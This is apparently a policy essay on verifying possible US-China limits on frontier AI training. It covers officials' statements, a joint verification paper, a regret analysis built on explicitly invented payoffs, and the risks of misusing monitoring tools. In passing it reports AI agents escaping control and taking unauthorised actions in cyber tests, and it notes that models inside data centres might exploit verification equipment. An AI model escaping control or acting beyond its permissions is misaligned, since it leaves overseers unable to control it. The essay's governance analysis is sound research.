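When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Cankaya and colleagues quote the remark as a reason for their work.

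Trump has mostly talked about winning. After the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he put its lead over China at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. So he may accept cheap precautions, but nothing he said suggests that he would accept a cap on training if it could be verified.

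Bessent said the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to stay at the frontier because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also said the government was tightening limits on chips and on remote access to them (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

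Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for slowing down in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said that American companies could slow down on their own only by as much as their lead over China. Qian quotes the passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

The size of the lead therefore matters. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates it at 6.5 months, based on dozens of AI tests. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put it at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Trump's own estimate is 12 to 18 months. If American companies halved their rate of progress while Chinese companies kept theirs, a lead of 6.5 months would last 13 months, and a lead of 12 to 18 months would last two to three years. If American companies paused completely, the smaller lead would last only 6.5 months. These figures assume that Chinese companies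 would progress just as fast without new American models to learn from. If they depend on copying, the lead would last longer.

Trump used the lead as a reason to share less and keep going, although on Amodei's reasoning, his larger estimate of the lead should make a slowdown easier to accept. Qian found the same problem when she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the implicit one seemed to be "the larger, the better". She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

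Qian traces this attitude to anxiety about China. Evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet commentators keep describing China as catching up. If years of test scores have not reassured American officials, evidence of Chinese restraint might not either. But some of the anxiety is about a secret advantage that public tests would miss, and verification is meant to find secret work.

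Amodei also wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Such measures might give American companies more room to slow down alone, but they also antagonise the government whose cooperation a longer slowdown would need.

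Chinese officials speak more warmly about joint rules. In July Xi warned that AI could escape human control and called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI advocates an agreement and chose the statements to show that China is willing. ChinaFile describes critics who expect Beijing to use the talks mainly to complain about export controls. A country that is behind also gains more from rules that restrain the leader, so its support for rules in general is weak evidence that it would let inspectors into its own data centres.

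US politics may be shifting. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and an analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said this could make it harder for Trump to deliver what he has promised Xi. Later that month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her demand does not commit her party, and the election was fought over many issues, so it is weak evidence of how fast voters want AI to develop.

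### The joint paper of 24 November

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation that works on international cooperation, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by 12 authors from several countries, including China. The paper examines what past cooperation can teach the two countries and where its limits lie. One author, Wang Dong of Peking University, runs a research project there on international "guardrails" for AI, funded by Qiming Venture Partners (iGCU, *Experts Discuss Building Global Consensus on AI Guardrails at Peking University*, 2026). In March, researchers from the forum had met scholars at Fudan University to compare how their countries regulate frontier AI (China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*).

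The authors agree that verification can make a country more confident that others are keeping their safety commitments, and that this could widen the range of risks on which the United States and China cooperate. They present the work as preparation for more capable AI, which may need more ambitious measures. They say that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry.

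Shih and colleagues study how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For instance, an inspector can't check the goal that AI should always remain under human control, but could check a claim that a company ran a named set of tests on a model before releasing it.

The paper then discusses three approaches to checking claims, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The terms roughly fit the tools in the earlier sections, though other readers might draw the boundaries differently:

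| Approach | Tools that seem to fit it | Main source of distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Inspectors, auditors, embedded evaluators and interviews | People may see secrets, or miss what the owner hides |
| Proof-based | Signed statements, hashes, re-run samples and zero-knowledge proofs | The evidence covers only declared work, and some of it depends on trusted chips |
| Infrastructure-based | Chip counts, power probes and network gateways | Someone has to make, install and maintain the instruments |

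Shih and colleagues call the approaches complementary. For example, if every powerful model had to pass certain tests before release, an evaluator could watch the tests but would not know whether the company later released a different model. A signed record could link the tested model to the released one. Neither the evaluator nor the record would reveal an untested model trained on undeclared chips, so the verifier would still need to account for the chips.

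Technical evidence of compliance has other supporters in both countries. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) of Tsinghua University pointed to a report by Britain's AI Security Institute of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in controlled cyber tests. An article in Lawfare argues that the two countries could check compliance with a treaty using proofs that keep the underlying data private.

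Shih and colleagues also discuss how to develop verification tools that both countries trust. This matters because, in the H20 dispute, an American proposal for location checks was enough to make Beijing suspect a backdoor. Joint research may be possible before the governments agree on anything else. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm, and concludes that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas. Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both papers, and Ben Harack, the lead author of the Oxford report on verification, worked on the 2025 paper, so the agreement between these works is not fully independent.

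Export controls would complicate the experiments. Both power-cable studies described earlier used Nvidia's H200. Bessent said in November that this was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, so researchers in both countries could in principle have repeated the tests on the same hardware. But he also said that Chinese companies had ordered few. The new limits on remote access could also prevent Chinese researchers from logging in to a shared test cluster in a third country.

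One way round this would be to publish a design, have each country build and attack its own copy, and compare the results. The Carnegie Endowment suggests something similar for safety work in general, in which the two countries advance on parallel tracks instead of negotiating a binding agreement. Separate tests would also expose less about each country's hardware. But a laboratory could keep the best attack it finds to itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that published work on verification can serve as a guide for evaders, and in a joint programme the likely evaders would help write that work.

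The paper shows that Chinese and Western specialists can work together on verification during a dispute over chips. It is weak evidence of what their governments want, because people who agree to write such a paper already think the subject is worthwhile.

### Which comes first, the tools or the will

Harack and colleagues think the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. If so, verification research could help create a political opening. The underlying reason, according to Wagman (2026) in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, is that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

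Research could also make discussions of an agreement more concrete. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that detailed verification proposals have this effect. For example, negotiators who know that a meter can distinguish training from inference can discuss a rule about training, but without such a tool they may settle for a general statement about risk.

The physicist Allan Krass, who wrote about nuclear arms control, argued by contrast that verification can help only when both sides already want an agreement. On this view, a government that doesn't want one can always find another fault in the tools, while a government that does will accept imperfect checks. The response to the Kazakhstan stations fits his view, because the American government still wanted to keep testing even though the seismographs worked.

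The two positions lead to different expectations:

| | If verifiability is the obstacle | If political will is the obstacle | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for refusing a limit | Fear of undetected cheating | A wish to stay ahead | Trump and Bessent stressed the American lead. Vance's earlier remark was about China's response |
| What comes before an opening | Progress on verification tools | A political change or a shock | Talks followed summit diplomacy and AI incidents |
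| Effect of a working tool | Governments consider limits they had ruled out | Governments ignore it until they want a limit | Nobody had a complete system to offer |

The order of events supports Krass's view. OpenAI's agents escaped in July, company employees and executives called for pacing, and the two governments announced their channel in September. Experiments on power monitoring appeared the same year, but the published reasons for the talks were the dangers of AI and the wider effort to stabilise relations. Pressure for verification tools came mainly from researchers and companies. IFP recommended that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, but the results officials described in September and November included no such work.

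The understanding on military AI also fits his view, but is weaker evidence. Both presidents made a promise that neither can check, which suggests that leaders who want an understanding don't always wait for verification. But they gave up little by making it. A cap on training would require American companies to give up part of a commercial lead, so a government would have more reason to demand proof before accepting it.

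The events do not refute Harack and colleagues, who say only that feasibility can depend on verification. No working check on AI training exists yet, so no government has had the chance to reject one. Trump might oppose a limit he could verify as strongly as one he couldn't, or he might have given limits little thought because nobody could offer him a verifiable one. His public statements don't show which is true.

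Both explanations may be incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may block verification before technical limits do. Two willing governments with good instruments would still have to decide who may enter a privately owned data centre, who pays when a check interrupts its work, and what happens after a violation, a question the paper leaves open. Research on instruments alone will not answer these questions, though a pilot in a working data centre could reveal some of them early.

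The choice between the two views also depends on how much the limit would require each side to give up. Trump says he wants moderate safety rules, and Bessent has talked about sharing methods for testing models before release. A mutual promise to run such tests would be a small further step, and both sides could find it easier to make if they could check that the released model was the one tested. If fear of cheating is holding back even this promise, research on signed records could help soon. Public statements in 2026 suggest that Washington, at least, lacks the will for a long pause in training, and better tools would probably not be enough to change that.

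IFP's recommendation offers a way to learn more with little commitment. Officials in the dialogue could ask for a joint demonstration of one tool on a few chips, without promising to use it. If the governments refused even this small step, Krass's explanation would seem more plausible. If they agreed and then began to discuss limits they had previously avoided, that would support Harack and colleagues. The presidents are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

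## Weighing the investment when the race structure is unknown

Nobody knows whether the United States and China are in a coordination race, an arms race or a winner-take-all race. Trump's public remarks suggest that he wants to win, while Hassabis and Amodei have said they would rather everyone stopped together. An election or a serious accident could change the situation within a year. Anyone deciding now whether to fund verification research has no agreed probabilities for these three kinds of race.

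*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the main forces interact, how likely the outcomes are, or how much each outcome is worth. Experts on AI races disagree on all three. In Gan's model, for example, cheaper monitoring can only help, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, faster news can do harm.

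Lempert and colleagues look for near-term actions that do reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across many plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values. They object to the usual method of making a best forecast and picking the option that does best under it, because such a plan can fail badly when the forecast is wrong. In their method, a computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios and searches for those in which a favoured plan does badly, and planners then revise the plan.

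Robust plans usually change as new information arrives. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) includes a worked example on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century, in which no fixed strategy was robust. It describes a climate policy with a "safety valve", which ensures that emissions fall but stops the cuts from becoming too expensive.

People can use this method without first settling their disagreements. Someone who expects the United States and China to trust each other and someone who expects them to compete until one wins could support the same research budget for different reasons.

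### An invented example

Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best choice for a given future. Funders can use it to compare choices without estimating how likely each future is. A cautious funder can pick the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

The payoffs below are invented and use units in which a full research programme costs 1. The regret for each choice is in brackets.

| | Coordination race | Arms race | Winner-take-all race | Largest regret |
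|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest now | 29 (0) | 4 (0) | −0.8 (0.8) | 0.8 |
| Wait until a treaty is in sight | 14 (15) | 1 (3) | 0 (0) | 15 |
| Never invest | 0 (29) | 0 (4) | 0 (0) | 29 |

These numbers follow from one possible set of assumptions. Tools that are ready in time are worth 30 in a coordination race, 5 in an arms race, where an agreement is harder to reach, and only 0.2 in a winner-take-all race, where their few uses don't involve a treaty. Investing now always costs 1. A funder who waits pays only when a treaty comes into sight, but the tools then arrive late and deliver half of their value in the coordination race and two fifths in the arms race. In the winner-take-all race no treaty comes into sight, so the funder who waits spends nothing.

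Investing now has by far the smallest maximum regret, though in a winner-take-all race either alternative does better by 0.8. On these numbers, verification research doesn't help in every kind of race, but little is lost when it doesn't help.

The result doesn't depend on the large payoff in the coordination race. Without that column, the largest regret is still 0.8 for investing and 3 for waiting.

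### Lead time

The payoffs of investing and waiting differ because the tools take time to build. Suppose the political opening lasts 36 months in a coordination race and 30 months in an arms race, and that tools are useful only in the months when they work. If they take 18 months to build, a funder who waits for the opening misses half of it in a coordination race and three fifths of it in an arms race, which gives the payoffs of 14 and 1 in the table. Other lead times give the following results.

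| Time needed to build the tools | Payoff from waiting, coordination race | Payoff from waiting, arms race | Largest regret from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 months | 19 | 2 | 10 |
| 18 months | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| 24 months | 9 | 0 | 20 |
| 36 months | 0 | 0 | 29 |

Lead times for verification tools range from almost nothing for chip counts to several years for new mechanisms inside chips, so a funder can safely leave some tools until diplomats ask for them. The case for funding early is strongest for the slow ones, such as secure processors and any equipment that both sides would have to examine before trusting it.

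Investing now also brings the full benefit only if the tools are ready before the opening comes. If a treaty became possible six months from now, a funder who had started an 18-month project today would still miss the first 12 months. In the coordination race, that funder would get 19, compared with 14 for waiting. Until the tools are finished, each month of head start is worth about 0.8 in the coordination race and 0.2 in the arms race.

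### What would change the answer

Maximum regret does not depend on how likely each future is. Suppose a funder is confident that the odds are 2 percent for a coordination race, 8 percent for an arms race and 90 percent for a winner-take-all race. Investing now then yields 0.58 + 0.32 − 0.72 = 0.18 on average, and waiting yields 0.28 + 0.08 = 0.36. Waiting is better on average, even though its maximum regret is almost 19 times as large.

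With the same four-to-one ratio between arms races and coordination races, waiting is better when the chance of a winner-take-all race is above about 87 percent. The threshold is 79 percent if the only alternative is an arms race and 95 percent if it is a coordination race. A funder only needs to judge whether the chance is above the threshold, not estimate it exactly. Someone who considers a treaty very unlikely may still put the chance of a winner-take-all race below the threshold, because negotiations can also fail in an arms race.

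The other weak point is possible harm in the winner-take-all column. If the research caused harm worth more than 14.2 there, on top of its cost, the regret from investing would exceed 15 and waiting would become the cautious choice. A side benefit worth more than 0.8 in that column would instead make investing best in every future. That benefit could come from the uses described earlier that need no treaty, such as preventing the theft of models, but only to the extent that the research improves on what companies would build anyway.

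### Paying for part of the research first

Economists use real-options reasoning for decisions such as when to open a mine. A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a fixed price. The holder can lose no more than the price of the option, so more uncertainty makes it more valuable. A mine owner who waits to open the mine also holds an option, because they keep their money while learning more about the price of the metal.

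Both ideas apply to verification research. Funding it now creates the ability to verify a treaty, while delaying keeps the money available and avoids building tools that nobody will want. Funding the work in stages can provide some of both benefits.

Suppose the funder spends a quarter of the budget now on prototypes, training and attempts to break the tools, and this cuts the remaining lead time from 18 months to nine. The funder spends the rest only if a treaty starts to look likely. With the same invented numbers, this option yields 21.5 in the coordination race, 2.5 in the arms race and −0.25 in the winner-take-all race. If those races have probabilities of 2, 8 and 90 percent, it averages 0.41, more than either waiting or investing in full. Its largest regret is 7.5, half that of waiting but far above the 0.8 for investing in full.

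At those odds, early spending beats waiting only if it speeds up the slow steps enough to cut the lead time by at least seven and a half months. Training engineers and finding design flaws may save that much time, because a larger budget later can't easily make up for years of missing experience. Buying a large cluster of today's chips probably wouldn't shorten the lead time enough.

A staged programme also needs agreed signals for when to expand or stop. There would be reason to expand if the US–China dialogue requested a joint demonstration, and reason to drop a tool's design if an independent team repeatedly fooled the tool cheaply.

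### An option that can expire

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, warns that the signals may come too late. He asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. He considers a system in which governments ban training runs above a compute limit, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track new chip production, and restrict research that would undermine the limit.

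He lists 15 ways governments could lose this ability and judges how easily they could reverse each one. The last column of the table is a separate assessment of what verification research could contribute.

| Reversibility, according to Barnett | Developments | What verification research could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms, new kinds of AI that need much less compute, and the creation or release of catastrophically dangerous or autonomous models | Little, although better controls on what leaves a data centre could make theft harder |
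| Difficult | Loss of track of existing chips, chip production spread across more suppliers, training spread across small sites, failed research limits, society's dependence on AI, geopolitical change | Some, mainly through chip tracking and network monitoring |
| Reversible | Cheating on chip monitoring, AI companies' political influence, states' refusal of inspections, weak enforcement | A good deal on cheating, and possibly on refusal |

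Verification research helps most with problems that Barnett considers reversible, but there is still reason to hurry. Although a government could fix a poor monitoring system later, a good one that arrived after the irreversible changes would have little left to monitor.

The creation of the first dangerous model matters most here. Training it might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips could then run it, so inspectors would have to watch many small clusters instead of a limited number of large data centres. Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because developers make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copy survives.

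Better algorithms could make the tools outdated, but estimates of how fast vary. IFP puts the yearly gain in training efficiency at tenfold, while Barnett cites other estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At the lower rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 after four years. At the higher rate, it would need fewer than 30 after two.

A closing window therefore makes delay more harmful, but it also makes the tools less likely ever to be useful. Very rapid algorithmic progress, for example, could leave nothing worth verifying by the time anyone had built them. If there were an even chance that the window had closed before a treaty came into sight, the invented payoffs in the coordination race would fall from 29 to 14 for investing now and from 14 to 6.5 for waiting. Investing now would still be better, but by 7.5 instead of 15.

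Barnett argues that governments should act early instead of waiting for clear evidence, because nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. He recommends funding tools that monitor chips, tracking existing chips and keeping chip production concentrated. He stresses that none of this would halt AI development. A sceptic could reply that the points of no return may be decades away or already behind us. His conclusion is persuasive only for measures whose burden is small enough to justify in all those cases. Research is much less burdensome than his proposals to consolidate chips, which would change who can buy them.

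Barnett also says that rivals who don't trust the monitoring could demand full access to each other's computing records, or switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Either could make restraint possible without new tools, but the parties would have to give up much more. On this view, the research mainly reduces that sacrifice by letting people keep using existing AI. This matters a great deal to a government that would accept a limit on training but not an end to AI services.

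MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), describes the risk of human extinction from current trends as unacceptable and makes preserving the ability to restrict AI the main goal of governance research. Barnett's argument requires only the weaker premise that governments may someday want to restrict AI.

### How much to spend on being ready

Winter and Bullock (2026), who oppose a treaty, make a similar argument in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation now while building the ability to regulate competently later. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, that its capabilities and risks are very uncertain, that a technology with such military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that the capacity to provide this oversight takes years to build.

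They call the strategy radical because it sets almost no upper limit on the money and political effort a government should devote to keeping options open. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of being useless, a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would justify its cost many times over.

Winter and Bullock do not apply this reasoning to treaty verification. Their proposals include reporting rules, whistleblower protections, testing of AI models, stronger security against theft and better government recruitment. They think a treaty banning frontier AI development has no realistic chance soon and would be a bad idea anyway. Their measures work without a foreign rival's consent, whereas the main use of verification tools requires it. So someone could accept all four assumptions and still give verification a low priority.

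The fourth assumption supports research on the slower tools. The argument about unlimited spending supports it less than it seems to, because it would justify almost any project with a small chance of helping. Money may be plentiful when the stakes are this high, but good security engineers are still scarce, and the argument doesn't help a government decide whether to assign its best ones to verification or to protecting models from theft.

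The case for flexible rules also applies to verification tools. A vetoed California bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent under $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its leading system. A tool built around a fixed threshold could become outdated just as quickly, so researchers should build tools whose limits negotiators can change.

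### The five low-regret criteria

In August 2026 IFP proposed five criteria for policies that governments could adopt before they know how dangerous automated AI research will be. It says all 23 of its proposals meet them. Verification research does well on most criteria, but the tools it produces do less well once companies or governments install them.

| IFP's criterion | Research | Installed tools |
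|---|---|---|
| Target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm | Met, because research restricts nobody | Depends on the tool. A power probe detects harmless training as well |
| Avoid slowing the spread of existing AI | Met, apart from the chips used in tests | Checks use some computing, but could prevent blanket shutdowns |
| Have low costs, or clear benefits even if the risks don't materialise | Met on cost, partly on benefits | Uncertain, because nobody has priced a complete system |
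| Don't systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries | Met if the results are open to all | Not met if only the cautious install them |
| Don't create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse | Mostly met, but depends on who runs the programme | The hardest criterion to meet |

Besides the tens of millions of dollars for a prototyping cluster, IFP cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a small demonstration data centre with very strong security, and $277–345 million for a full-scale version. A pilot data centre for verification would be a different facility, but these figures suggest the research would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The US government spent at a comparable rate on Vela in 1961, after adjusting for inflation.

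The criterion on cautious countries conflicts with IFP's call for tighter export controls, which IFP thinks could help extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. It expects a longer lead to give the United States more leverage in negotiations and more time for safety work. But in the models described earlier, a leader that is confident of winning has the least reason to accept a pause. A rival that expects to fall further behind may also suspect that American verification tools are meant to extend the lead. Tightening the controls could therefore reduce the value of the verification research.

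IFP's proposed consortium may do poorly on the misuse criterion, because officials and leading AI companies would choose what the tools check. IFP's own example of misuse is a system that concentrates power in a small group of companies. Including smaller firms, independent researchers and foreign institutes would reduce that danger, but it would somewhat slow work that IFP wants done quickly.

Meeting the criteria shows only that preparing to slow AI would do little harm if a slowdown turned out to be unnecessary. It doesn't settle whether slowing AI would be wise, and Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the IFP report, that they aren't certain the benefits outweigh the downsides.

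### What the payoffs leave out

The invented table counts the budget as the only cost of research. Critics could point to at least three others.

Verification needs experts in chip security, cryptography and data centre engineering, and AI companies need the same people to protect their models and contain their own systems. Suppose the loss of these people's other work raises the cost of the programme from 1 to 3. If the alternative to a coordination race is a winner-take-all race, the chance of a coordination race must then exceed about 16 percent, rather than 5 percent, for investing now to beat waiting. The regret ranking doesn't change until the cost exceeds about 15. A shortage of these experts therefore matters much more to a funder who relies on estimated probabilities than to one who wants to minimise the largest possible regret.

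Supporters can reply that much of the work overlaps, since controls on what leaves a data centre serve both purposes. Prizes and training can also draw in new people, although newcomers need years to become experts and existing specialists would have to teach them. Public money might add little if private donors are ready to pay. IFP concedes that the National Science Foundation should spend its limited funds elsewhere if philanthropists fund the work.

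The second drawback is false confidence. A government might slow down because a monitor shows that its rival has stopped, when the rival has learned to fool the monitor. In Gan's arms race example, waiting while the rival advances is the worst outcome a country can have, so a weak tool can leave a government worse off than no tool. If early research had a one-in-ten chance of causing a mistake that lowered the payoff by 50 in the invented units, the expected payoff from investing in the arms race column would fall from 4 to −1, below the 1 for waiting.

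Contrary to that comparison, the funder who waited may not have safer tools. Engineers who start only when a treaty is in sight have less time to find flaws, and diplomats have more reason to overlook them. Early research reduces the danger of relying on flawed tools if independent teams attack the tools and publish how often their attacks succeed, but increases it if a successful demonstration under friendly conditions persuades officials that the problem is solved.

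Some checks could also weaken a data centre's defences. IFP recommends keeping its proposed verifiable data centre separate from the one designed for maximum security, because verification equipment may give spies, disloyal employees or the AI models inside more ways to attack the facility. Researchers can measure this risk on a test cluster before anyone installs the equipment in a working data centre.

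The third drawback is that a government could take the equipment it uses to monitor a rival's chips and use it on its own citizens. The danger varies by tool. A power probe shows little more than whether a chip is training a model, while an AI inspector that reads records could search people's private conversations with chatbots if its operator removed the limits on its questions.

Verification tools could also concentrate control over compute. Barnett proposes that new chips should have to prove their location to work, and that governments should limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards renting from large cloud companies. This would make chips easier to track, but it would also let whoever controlled the location system switch off other people's computers, and it would leave small firms and universities dependent on a few suppliers. *On restraining AI development for the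 sake of safety* describes a similar tendency in many international schemes to restrain AI, and raises the concern that they could cede ground to authoritarian governments. It still concludes that societies should try hard to become able to restrain AI.

Winter and Bullock leave expanded emergency powers out of their proposals because of this danger. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War used powers intended for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They reply to critics that many ways of preparing give governments little new power over citizens. For verification, this would mean building tools that show only whether an agreed limit holds, that outsiders can inspect, and that cannot disable a chip.

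A funder can insist on those features in its own projects but can't control what others build from the results. A state could require location locks on every chip sold at home without any rival's agreement, so the tools that are easiest to abuse may also be the easiest to deploy. But governments that want such tools can fund them without help from a treaty research programme, and the Chip Security Act shows that demand for location checks already exists.

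The regret ranking reverses only if the added harm in the winner-take-all race exceeds 14.2. If the harm from an abuse of power were 300, ten times the value of working tools in the coordination race, the research would have to raise the probability of abuse by almost five percentage points. Nobody has estimated this effect. It is hard to believe that a power meter could raise the probability that much, but a programme to put remote locks on most of the world's AI chips might.
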